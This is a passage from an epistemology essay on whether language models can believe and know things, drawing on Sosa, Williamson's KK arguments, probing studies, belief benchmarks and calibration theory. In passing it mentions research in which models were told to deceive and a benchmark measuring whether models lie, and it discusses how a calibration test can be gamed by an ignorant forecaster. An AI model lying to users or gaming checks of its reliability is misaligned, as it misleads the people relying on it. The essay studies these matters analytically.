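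Grimm finds most of Sosa's arguments for the superiority of reflective knowledge unsatisfying too. If he doubts that his bank is open on Saturday, he can phone the bank without considering how reliable his memory is. He concludes that reflection is valuable mainly because it gives people a kind of autonomy over their beliefs, which is closer to a moral good than an epistemic one. The bank example is fair, but Grimm's doubt comes from a friend who says that local banks are cutting their hours. A predictor that gets no such warning has to detect for itself when to check.

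None of this restricts the higher grade to people. Neta (2015), reviewing Sosa's *Judgment and Agency*, observes that the performances of mechanisms can also be accurate, adroit and apt. Sosa insists that people who judge are free and responsible in a way that mechanisms are not, but Neta finds no structural difference in the book that explains this.

### Which risks count?

Other critics raise a problem for full aptness with a third player, who knows her range and shoots from just inside it. A fan throws a tomato that would have made her miss, but it hits a man who happens to stand up in the next row. She could easily have missed, so by Sosa's definition her shot is not fully apt. Yet no coach would blame her, and a coach would tell her to stop if she checked the crowd for people about to throw things before every shot.

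The critics therefore propose that full aptness should require protection only from risks worth monitoring. A risk is worth monitoring if doing so improves the balance between how often a performer succeeds and how much she gets done, by enough to justify the effort. Players often misjudge their range, so that risk is worth monitoring, unlike the risk of tomatoes.

This gives the right result for the third player but the wrong one for Henry. Fake barns are about as rare as tomato throwers, and checking the back of every barn would be impractical. So Henry's belief counts as fully apt under the looser definition, and Sosa can no longer explain why so many philosophers feel that Henry doesn't know. The strict definition gets Henry right but the player wrong. Carter and McKenna's defence does not help, because the player had no more sign of the tomato than Henry would have had of a fake.

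The critics prefer the looser definition, which also seems more sensible for a predictor. Under that definition, the bounds worth grasping depend on the cases the predictor regularly handles. A chatbot gets questions about obscure people every day, so its designers can't dismiss such questions as far-fetched.

### The height of a tree

If an argument in Timothy Williamson's book *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000) is right, even someone who monitors every risk worth monitoring will not find exactly where their knowledge ends. Williamson argues against the *KK principle*, which is the claim that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. In *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, Dokic and Égré (2009) describe his argument as a reductio, which assumes a claim in order to derive a contradiction from it.

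Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. He can see that it is not 0 inches tall, but he cannot judge its height to the inch. A 665-inch tree would look the same to him, so he does not know that this one is not 665 inches tall. In general, if the tree is *i* + 1 inches tall, he does not know that it is not *i* inches tall. This is his margin for error. Here *h* stands for the tree's height in inches and K for "Magoo knows that".

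1. Magoo has thought about his eyesight and knows his margin for error. So for every *i*, K(if K(*h* ≠ *i*), then *h* ≠ *i* + 1).
2. Magoo knows whatever follows logically from things he knows.
3. By the KK principle, if K*p*, then KK*p*.
4. Magoo can see that the tree has some height, so K(*h* ≠ 0).
5. From 3 and 4, KK(*h* ≠ 0).
6. Taking *i* = 0 in line 1 and combining it with line 5, line 2 gives K(*h* ≠ 1).
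7. The same reasoning takes Magoo from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and eventually to K(*h* ≠ 666).
8. But *h* = 666, and nobody can know something false.

Line 4 is hard to deny, so we have to reject at least one of the first three. Williamson rejects the KK principle. Without it, line 5 does not follow from line 4. Magoo surely knows that he knows the tree is not 0 inches tall, but somewhere between 0 and 666 inches he must know something without knowing that he knows it.

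Line 2 also seems open to objection, because no real person draws every conclusion that follows from what they know. One response in Williamson's *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* is to accept that Magoo is an idealised reasoner. If even he cannot satisfy the KK principle, ordinary people can hardly be expected to.

Williamson's later example shows how the principle fails, and it does not need a chain of 666 steps. Someone looks from a distance at an unmarked clock face with one hand. Suppose the hand points to 12 and she can rule out only positions more than three minutes from the true one. She knows that the hand is within three minutes of 12. But for all she can tell, it points to two minutes past. If it did, she could not rule out five minutes past, so she would not know that it was within three minutes of 12. She therefore does not know that she knows this. The most she knows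 that she knows is that the hand is within six minutes of 12, and each further "knows that" adds another three minutes to the margin.

Williamson points out that in the simple version of the model, this observer in effect knows exactly how wide the margin for error in her eyesight is. She still cannot tell which claims about the hand she knows, because that depends on where the hand is. A predictor might likewise know its overall error rate precisely and be unable to tell whether a particular answer near the limit of its knowledge is reliable.

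Several critics question the margin. One objection is that line 1 is plausible only for what Magoo knows by sight alone. His knowledge that the tree is not 1 inch tall comes partly from reflection, so the margin may not apply to it, and the chain would stop after one step. But it is hard to see how reflection could help him distinguish heights that his eyes cannot. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, finds a gap where the quantity has the same value in all the close cases. For example, if a monument could not easily have been any other height, then a true belief about its height could not easily have been false, however rough the estimate. De Florio and Fano (2020), in *Williamson On the Margins of Knowledge*, argue that the reasoning fails in science, where researchers measure their experimental error. That may not save the KK principle, because the observer of the clock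 also knows her error.

### The case for knowing that one knows

Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco have helped revive the KK principle by explaining knowledge in terms of information. When conditions are normal, looking at the clock puts the observer in a state that she would be in only if the hand were in a certain region, so her state carries the information that it is there. As Williamson reconstructs the argument, this link is itself part of normal conditions, so the state also carries the information that she knows where the hand is. Greco's *Could KK Be OK?* (2014) adds that what counts as knowing shifts with context. He argues that the principle holds within any one context and only seems to fail when people move between contexts.

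Williamson replies that what is normal can change. Soon after women gained the vote, it was normal for them to vote, but it was not yet normal for this to be normal. He also argues that the account gives the observer too much insight into herself. To learn anything from the clock, she would have to be in a different state for every position of the hand, however finely one divides the dial, and each state would carry the information that she was in exactly that state. But a person has to measure her blood pressure even though her bodily state carries exact information about it.

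Even if Stalnaker and Greco are right, their principle does not provide a grasp of bounds. It applies to people who know, and does not imply that people who don't know can tell that they don't. On the simplest version of the account, a person in abnormal conditions knows nothing, and for all she can tell, conditions are normal. The sailor who takes his red-sky saying to the tropics is in this position.

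Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, ask how people find out that they know something. Someone packing for a holiday who wonders whether to take her address book recalls where each friend lives and concludes that she knows all the addresses. She does this by thinking about her friends, not her own mind. They state the method as the rule "If *p*, believe that you know that *p*." Anyone who applies it to something they know gets a true belief. By contrast, someone who hears the doorbell and infers that there is a visitor may be wrong, because the wiring might be faulty.

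They defend only the claim that someone who knows is *in a position* to know that they know, and they allow exceptions. For example, a man may be able to recall a friend's number only by dialing it. He knows the number, but he can't use this knowledge in reasoning, so he can't infer that he has it. The bird network can't reason about its outputs, so it would be an exception too.

Williamson objects that Das and Salow sort beliefs by whether they have the same basis, when what matters is how similar their bases are. Turning the clock's hand by one degree produces a similar case, but repeating this until the hand is halfway round produces a dissimilar one. A more practical limitation for a predictor is that the rule produces "I know" after every sincere answer, so it cannot separate the good answers from the bad. A man who applies it while sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will conclude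 that he knows it.

*Abominable KK Failures* argues that denying the principle leads to absurd statements. In Dorst's example, Kim, a nervous exam candidate, knows that Padua is in Italy but is in no position to know that she knows it. Dorst assumes that she is certain of exactly those things she is in a position to know, so she is certain that Padua is in Italy but leaves open that she doesn't know it. Someone who is certain that it will rain but unsure whether it will be cold should be certain that if it is cold, it will rain. Likewise, Kim should be certain that if she doesn't know that Padua is in Italy, it is in Italy. By Dorst's assumption, she is also in a position to know this. She should even accept a bet that counts only if she doesn't know that Padua is in Italy, and that wins her one cent if it is there and loses her a dollar if it isn't.

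Nobody could sensibly say "If I don't know that Padua is in Italy, it's in Italy", and Dorst takes this as evidence for the KK principle. Critics answer that ordinary rules of conversation can explain why the sentence sounds wrong, and that whether someone can know it depends on which theory of "if" is correct. An odd-sounding sentence is fairly slight evidence about what people can know, particularly when critics can point to odd consequences of the KK principle too.

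Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, give a counterexample to the KK principle, the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Doubting Dudley says that he knows he has hands but lacks the hundredth level of knowledge, where each level is knowing that he has the one before. He is sincere, and he never believes anything he knows to be false, so he does not know that he has the hundredth level. But by the KK principle, anyone who knows they have hands has every level, so Dudley would not even know that he has hands. Das and Salow's weaker version survives this, because Dudley could be in a position to know all these things but too stubborn to believe them.

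### A rough grasp

If Williamson is right, the basketball player can never learn exactly which shots are in her range, however hard she trains. Suppose she is reliable up to seven metres and can judge any distance to within half a metre. Then she can know that a shot is in range only from 6.5 metres or closer. Between 6.5 and seven metres her shots are still apt, but she cannot know that they are. To know that she knows, she would have to be within six metres. Each further level of knowledge brings her another half metre closer, so at the fourteenth she would have to stand directly under the basket. A theory that required a complete grasp of her range for any good shot would therefore imply that she can make almost none.

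Sosa requires only one of these levels, and only for the higher grade. With it, the player passes up half a metre of good shots, but she no longer shoots from ten metres in the belief that it is much the same as five. A language model could have this sort of grasp if it could tell that its answers were reliable about Curie and unreliable about the forgotten botanist, even if it was unsure about the chemists in between.

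## Can a language model believe anything, and so know it?

Goldman and Sosa both explain what turns a true belief into knowledge, so their theories apply to a language model only if it has beliefs. So far, we have assumed that the model answering questions about Marie Curie and the forgotten botanist does.

A common reason for doubting that language models have beliefs is that they only predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants rather than for believing truths, yet people track the truth about some things. Similarly, a model might predict text better if it represented which sentences are true. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model does this, and propose four conditions for counting an internal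 representation as something like a belief.

### Looking inside the model

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that this would work on a model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers can read and alter a model's internal numbers. They often use a *probe*, a small separate program that learns to tell whether a sentence is true using only the model's internal numbers as it processes the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

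| Condition | What it requires | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned | Try the probe on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and does not change with the wording | Compare a sentence with its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other sentences |
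| Uniformity | The same representation works across subjects | Train the probe on sentences about cities and try it on numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it when answering | Alter the representation and see whether the answers change to match |

To illustrate the last test, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, then pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model starts recommending the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

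All four conditions come in degrees, and none is enough alone. One early set of probes was over 80% accurate on common facts, but Herrmann and Levinstein found that accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the sentences included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently detected a property that merely correlates with truth in simple sentences. Many properties do, such as being what most Westerners believe. Those beliefs are also fairly coherent, so a coherence test may not reveal that a probe is detecting them instead of truth.

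Studies disagree about whether language models represent truth in a consistent way. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that capable models, unlike weaker ones, have a consistent "truth direction", a line through the space of internal numbers along which true and false sentences separate. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations and short questions. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, examined 16 open models and found that common probes gave no reliable direction that carried over to new material. In some settings, the probes did worse than asking the model directly.

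*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) applies all four conditions to its own probes and judges coherence only partly satisfied. It counts use as satisfied, partly because one probe's readings stayed stable when the researchers told the models to deceive. The stable readings show that the representation is more than a copy of what the model is about to write, but not that the model relies on it. To show that it does, researchers would have to alter the representation, as in the umbrella example.

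Even a probe that passes these tests may be tracking how likely a statement sounds, a limitation that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges in its own probe. The study examines false statements that people of a past era believed. The signal separating what the era believed from what it did not was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so a model may represent what a character would endorse separately from what is true.

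### What a model's choices reveal

Some philosophers, called *interpretationists*, think a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them, and that it is rational, predicts its actions well enough, regardless of its internal representations. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this view into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, social science experiments whose results the models had to forecast, and games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who has the secret role of werewolf. Each model got 16 separate prompts per case. Three asked how likely something was, such as a certain player being the werewolf, and 13 asked for a decision. Some of the decisions were whether to take a bet that won *r* points if the player was the werewolf and lost one point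 otherwise. Such a bet is worth taking if the probability that the player is the werewolf is above 1/(*r* + 1). A model with a 25% degree of belief that the player is the werewolf should therefore refuse the bet at *r* = 2, where the threshold is 33.3%, and accept it at *r* = 4, where the threshold is 20%.

Smolin and Wilder assume that for each case the model has a single degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1. The probability that it says yes to decision *j* is then given by

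logit Pr(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0,

where logit(*x*) is log(*x*/(1 − *x*)). Because β*ⱼ* is positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. They estimate *z* from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others. If the model answered each prompt on some separate basis, one number could not predict them all.

For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best models, they remained accurate even in an area that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the equation. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often acted only at a higher probability if the prompt called the action a bet. In the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

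So the best models act, at least in yes-or-no decisions, much as if they had degrees of belief. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness could accept all these results and still deny that models believe anything, but that would be an objection to interpretationism and would need its own argument. The test also doesn't measure truth, since *z* predicts what the model will do and a model can be consistently wrong.

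A model can also have such a pattern without being able to describe it. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each rated on four attributes. An equation fitted to earlier choices predicted new ones 80% of the time. But the attribute the model named as most important was the one that mattered most in the equation only 61% of the time.

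It is less clear whether the belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation with it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two conversations with one model can therefore hold different beliefs about who the werewolf is, though they would presumably agree on facts about Curie.

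Beliefs should also respond sensibly to evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) finds that models were confident and accurate when given true evidence, but they handled conflicting evidence inconsistently and became less confident when given irrelevant evidence.

### Five definitions and a platypus

If a language model can have beliefs, we still need a way to tell which of them are knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) translates five definitions from philosophy into conditions a model must meet to know something.

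| Definition | A model knows *p* if |
|---|---|
| True belief | *p* is true, and the model is confident of *p* and everything that follows from it, and of nothing that contradicts it |
| Justified true belief | *p* is true, the model is confident of it, and sound reasoning or a source in the training text supports it |
| Basic knowledge | *p* is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
| Intellectual virtue | *p* is true, and the model is confident of it only because of an aim at the truth |
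| Useful prediction | the model probably meets the first definition for *p* and for its relevant consequences |

They try some of these on a small version of Meta's Llama 3 model. It answers that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs. But it also answers that mammals do not lay eggs, which would mean that platypuses are not mammals. By the first definition, Llama 3 does not know that platypuses are mammals.

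It does know this by the second definition. When asked to explain step by step, it listed the mammalian features that platypuses have and some that they lack. It also knows this by the last definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all the time.

The first verdict seems too harsh. A zoologist might tell a child that mammals don't lay eggs and still believe that platypuses are mammals, because people use such sentences as rules with exceptions, like "birds fly". People also don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. A mathematician can accept a set of axioms without believing every theorem that follows from them.

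A more reasonable test is whether a model that knows a fact also knows related facts. Someone who knows that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami should usually be able to say that he lives in Miami. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) treats a right answer as better evidence of a structured belief if the model also gets neighbouring facts right. Larger models do better on such tests. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures whether models lie, reports that the beliefs it elicits from larger models pass consistency checks more often. The platypus example is therefore a poor guide to what larger models can do.

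Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. When they asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups accepted that models could know things in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists).

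The two groups partly disagreed about what knowledge is. Of the computer scientists, 52% agreed that true belief is enough for knowledge, while 49% of the philosophers disagreed. Most people in both groups liked the virtue definition, which is probably the hardest to test on a model, since nobody has a settled way to tell whether an answer comes from aiming at the truth. The survey dates from 2024, and 11% of the philosophers is only about six people, so it is weak evidence of what either profession thinks now.

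### Knowledge without reflection

Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul suggest that language models have "instrumental knowledge". According to *LLMs don't know anything*, a reply by Goddu, Noë and Thompson, Yildirim and Paul's evidence is that models produce appropriate outputs, which suggests that the models infer the structure of a task. Yildirim and Paul think models may even have the "worldly" knowledge that people have.

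A natural account of instrumental knowledge requires that an answer be true, that the model have a state that functions as a belief when it completes tasks, and that the model use this state reliably. Like reliabilism, this account would allow a model to know when Curie was born without grasping its own bounds.

Goddu and colleagues object that this treats language models as agents when they are only models. A tide table contains many truths that sailors use reliably, but the table knows nothing. A language model differs from a tide table in that its internal states affect what it does. But a thermostat's temperature reading also affects what the thermostat does. If instrumental knowledge is to exclude thermostats, the state has to guide more than one kind of action. Smolin and Wilder's best models seem to meet this condition, since one degree of belief helped predict their bets, votes and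 stated probabilities.

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that models can acquire *tacit knowledge*, as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, a person has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single inner state explains all the behaviour that fits it. For example, an English speaker can form the plural of a word she has never heard before, even if she can't state the rule.

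For a fact such as the capital of Germany, this would mean that a single state underlies all of a model's answers about it. Fierro and colleagues note that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but give "Hamburg" when the sentence is worded differently. Such a model would have separate habits for different phrasings. But *The MASK Benchmark* cites research in which a model that had encoded the Eiffel Tower's location used it consistently across prompts. A model may therefore have tacit knowledge of some facts but not others. Tacit knowledge also requires no more grasp of bounds than instrumental knowledge does.

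DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, prefers not to attribute mental states to models and proposes judging their outputs as claims to knowledge, whatever happens inside the model. If someone asks when a package will arrive and a model with no access to shipping data answers "within 3-5 business days", the answer is unjustified whether or not the model believes it.

This works well for complaints about a chatbot, but it is hard to apply without looking beyond the output, because the same sentence would be fine if the model had checked the courier's database. DeVilling wants the force of an assertion to match the evidence the system has, and that evidence is a fact about the system. He also offers no test for his claim that models have no beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder's results now count against it, at least on an interpretationist view of belief.

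Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that models are reliable but denies that reliability produces knowledge. He holds that knowledge requires a rational agent who understands why a claim counts as true or, failing that, consistently evaluates the reliability of the claim's source. The agent also has a duty to do this within their areas of competence. In his view, models only pass on information that people have already justified.

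That is a fair description of a model that repeats Curie's birth year, but less so of one that multiplies two long numbers nobody has multiplied before. The duty is also an odd thing to require of a machine, as it was in BonJour's case against reliabilism. Evaluating sources is the most useful part of Hila's standard, because it allows people to know things they learned from experts. A model could in principle meet that requirement, but it would have to distinguish what someone believes from what is true.

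### Telling a belief from a fact

The KaBLE benchmark tests whether models can do this. In one task, a user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes even if X is false. James Zou, who led the study, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT he believes humans use only 10% of their brains and then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the idea is a myth.

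*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, reports that models scored 80.7% on questions about other people's beliefs but only 54.4% on questions about the user's. It also reports that the models did not firmly grasp that only truths can be known. The published version covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief was attributed to someone else, as in "Mary believes that…", they were only 1.6% less likely to do so.

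The newer models handled Mary's false beliefs well, so they can evidently separate belief from truth. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) offer an explanation for the failure with users' beliefs. They tested ten open models on 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

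The models' errors on false claims came largely from judging whether the claim was true instead of whether the speaker believed it. In a sample of their written reasoning, about 43% of responses mainly checked the claim's truth. On false claims, these responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

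Because the right answer is always yes, an instruction that merely made the models more agreeable would also have raised their scores. Another experiment suggests that agreeableness is not the whole explanation. Nguyen and Salim reduced a small Llama model's attention to the claim while it answered. Its accuracy on users' false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at recognising that claims of the same kind were false fell only from 83% to 80%. But most of the other models showed little or no such improvement.

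None of this shows that models lack beliefs of their own. Young children believe many things before they can reason about false beliefs, and a model that insists on correcting the user is, if anything, acting as though it has a view about brains. The models are in effect using Das and Salow's method of thinking about the world instead of about a mind. That method fails when the question is about somebody else's beliefs. It also can't reveal a model's own errors, just as it couldn't reveal the error of the man who was sure about Sydney.

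### When a monitor supplies the bounds

Developers can get around this by adding a separate monitor that estimates which answers are reliable. Suppose that half of a model's questions are about famous people and half about obscure ones, and that it gets 95% and 40% of them right, as before. A monitor lets through 90% of its answers about famous people and 10% of those about obscure people. The accuracy of the answers that users see is then

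(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 89.5%,

compared with 67.5% without the monitor. But the model still answers questions about the botanist as readily as before, so it has gained no grasp of its bounds. It is like the basketball player who doesn't know her range but now has a coach telling her when to shoot.

A player and coach together meet Sosa's requirements for the higher grade of knowledge. Likewise, a model and its monitor together might know Curie's birth year full well, while the model alone has only animal knowledge of it. This assumes that the combined system has beliefs, which researchers could test by running Smolin and Wilder's prompts on it.

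In some real systems, it matters whether we attribute beliefs to the model or to the whole system. Fierro and colleagues describe add-ons called *belief banks* that make a model's answers more consistent with one another. One design feeds the model's earlier statements back to it. In another, the add-on determines the final answer, so the system can assert something that the model alone would deny, and only the whole system could believe that answer.

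Users can know things this way too. A user who has seen the monitor's track record and relies only on answers it passes is evaluating a source, as Hila requires. She is like someone who knows about Norman's clairvoyance and bets on his visions. A user who believes every fluent answer does no such evaluation, and *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls treating such answers as authoritative knowledge a "fundamental epistemic misalignment". A reliabilist might still say this user knows Curie's birth year if the monitor makes the answers reliable enough.

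Hila's larger worry is that people who get reliable answers from models will stop working out why those answers are true, leaving fewer people able to justify what everyone believes. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) goes further and argues that the "intelligence" is in the humans, not the models. But even if everything a model can say came from people, it would not follow that only people know it, since a pupil who learns a date from a teacher knows it too.

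It also matters whether the monitor's verdict reaches the model. If only the user sees it, the model may use a bad answer in the next step of its work. If the verdict goes back to the model as text, it can act as a defeater in Goldman's sense, and a model able to use the verdict is no longer justified if it ignores it.

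## What does calibration measure, and does it show knowledge?

A monitor is only useful if its own estimates are good. This is hard to judge from a single case, because a monitor that gives an answer an 80% chance of being right also gives it a 20% chance of being wrong. Similarly, Foster and Hart (2021) point out in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* that nobody can prove a forecast of a 70% chance of rain wrong the next day, whether or not it rains. But if many days get this forecast and it rains on only 40% of them, the forecaster's estimates are too high.

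A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for every probability *p* that they use, the event happens on a share *p* of the occasions when they say *p*. If *f* is the forecast, and *Y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *f* = *p*) = *p* for every *p* in use.

For an AI system that answers questions, the event is usually that its answer is right, and the forecast is its confidence.

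Real records never match exactly, so researchers average the gaps. Suppose a forecaster makes *N* forecasts and uses the probability *pₖ* on *nₖ* occasions, and the event happens on *oₖ* of them. The *expected calibration error* is

Σ*ₖ* (*nₖ*/*N*) |*oₖ*/*nₖ* − *pₖ*|.

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, uses the same formula under the name "calibration score".

A language model may give thousands of answers with thousands of slightly different confidences. If each answer were its own group, every observed frequency would be 0 or 1, and even an ideal forecaster would look badly calibrated. Researchers therefore sort similar confidences into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose one bin runs from 50% to 100% and holds ten answers at 60% confidence, all of them right, and ten at 100%, of which six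 are right. The average confidence is 80% and 16 of the 20 answers are right, so the measured error is zero. Two narrower bins would give an error of 0.4 and show that the model is more reliable when it is less sure.

### Three forecasters

Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 50% every day. B says 80% on 50 days, and it rains on 40 of them. B says 20% on the other 50 days, and it rains on 10 of them. C says 100% when B says 80%, and 0% when B says 20%.

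A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B is more useful. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, distinguishes them. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. B is off by 0.2 on 80 days and by 0.8 on 20 days, so its score is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64)/100 = 0.16.

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, where *ō* is the overall frequency of the event,

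score = Σ*ₖ* (*nₖ*/*N*)(*oₖ*/*nₖ* − *pₖ*)² − Σ*ₖ* (*nₖ*/*N*)(*oₖ*/*nₖ* − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*).

The first term is the calibration error, this time with squared gaps. The second is *resolution*, which measures how far the forecasts separate days that turn out differently. The third is *uncertainty*, which depends only on the weather.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
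|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B: 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C: 100% or 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Siegert interprets calibration error and resolution as differences in score. Replacing each of C's forecasts with how often the event happened after that forecast gives B's forecasts and improves the score by 0.04, which is C's calibration error. B beats A, who always states the overall frequency, by 0.09, which is the resolution.

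C is right about rain as often as B is, on 80 days out of 100, but has no grasp of its bounds. A traveller who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 10% would get wet on ten days if they relied on C and on none if they relied on B.

Resolution can still overstate a forecaster's skill. Someone who says 70% in winter and 30% in summer may score well just by knowing the season. Siegert therefore recommends comparing forecasts with the best easily available alternative. In his example of European summer temperature forecasts from 1983 to 2009, a similar measure of resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees when the forecasts were compared with one based on the previous summer instead of one based on the long-run record.

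The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts. If the chance of rain is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Scores with this property are *strictly proper*. The average absolute difference is not strictly proper. It gives B 0.32 and C only 0.20, so it would encourage B to exaggerate.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper score splits into the same three parts, but these scores can rank forecasters differently. One such score is the logarithmic score, −log *p*, the penalty that developers use to train language models on text. A's penalty is 0.69 and B's is 0.50, but C's is infinite because it rained on ten days when C had ruled rain out. C therefore has the worst possible logarithmic score, even though it beats A on the Brier score.

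### Calibration without knowledge

Bröcker notes that calibration is easy for anyone who can state the overall frequency. Forecaster A had to know that half the days would be wet. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even that. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which may pick any sequence of wet and dry days. Using only the record of past forecasts and weather, a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can bring the stated probabilities as close as they like to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever the sequence.

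The forecaster needs the randomness because an opponent who knows a fixed forecasting rule can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The frequency of rain is then 100% after those forecasts and 0% after the rest, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster instead chooses between forecasts at random, as with a coin toss, the opponent has to decide the weather without knowing which forecast was chosen.

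Hart's proof begins with an easier problem, in which the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, including the probabilities of any random choices the opponent makes. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to a value on a fixed list. Over enough days, the frequencies of rain would settle near those chances by the law of large numbers. So for any strategy the opponent might use, a forecaster who knew it could be calibrated to within the rounding.

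The forecaster does not know the strategy, but the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, makes this knowledge unnecessary. In a game with finitely many moves where players may randomise, if a player has a good enough reply to each of the opponent's strategies, the player also has a single randomised strategy that is good enough against all of them. The same inference would be a fallacy elsewhere; as Hart points out, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. Hart calculates that *N*³ days are enough to get the expected calibration error down to 1/*N*, which means 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points and a million days for one point. Several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's result on the grounds that it "cannot be true".

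The minimax proof shows that a strategy exists but doesn't construct one. Foster and Hart give a simple one. For each possible forecast, the forecaster tallies the number of wet days that followed it minus the number it implied. Suppose 40% has been forecast on ten days, six of them wet, so its tally is +2, and 50% has been forecast on ten days, four of them wet, so its tally is −1. The forecaster now says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Rain would make the record for 40% worse and the record for 50% better, while a dry day would do the reverse. With these odds, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel out whether or not it rains, because the two forecasts are close together. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because it corrects the past record and predicts nothing.

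Foster and Hart suggest that good calibration in public forecasts should therefore not surprise us. In 2019 FiveThirtyEight, an American forecasting site, reported that events to which it gave a 10% chance had happened 9% of the time, over 107,962 forecasts. Foster and Hart do not accuse the site of hedging in this way. It may well have known a great deal about sport and elections, but the 9% figure does not show that it did.

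The theorem has less force against a system that cannot keep a tally of its results. The hedging forecaster has to find out each day's weather before making the next forecast, but a language model with fixed internal numbers never learns whether its earlier answers were right. If it is calibrated on new questions, it must have got something relevant from training, although that may be only an overall frequency, like A's knowledge that half the days are wet.

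### Tests that are harder to game

*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) shows that even a cleverer test than calibration will not expose an ignorant forecaster if the inspector sees only each day's forecast and outcome. Suppose a test has at least a 95% chance of passing anyone who states the true probabilities, whatever those probabilities are. An ignorant forecaster who knows the test in advance can then randomise their forecasts so that their chance of passing is as close to 95% as they like, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

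Shmaya's theorem covers all *Borel* tests, which are roughly those that an inspector could build up from conditions on finite stretches of the record. Some tests outside this class are exceptions, but Shmaya's proof that they exist relies on the axiom of choice, and they have no practical use. The proof of the main theorem doesn't show how to cheat, so gaming some tests may take a lot of work.

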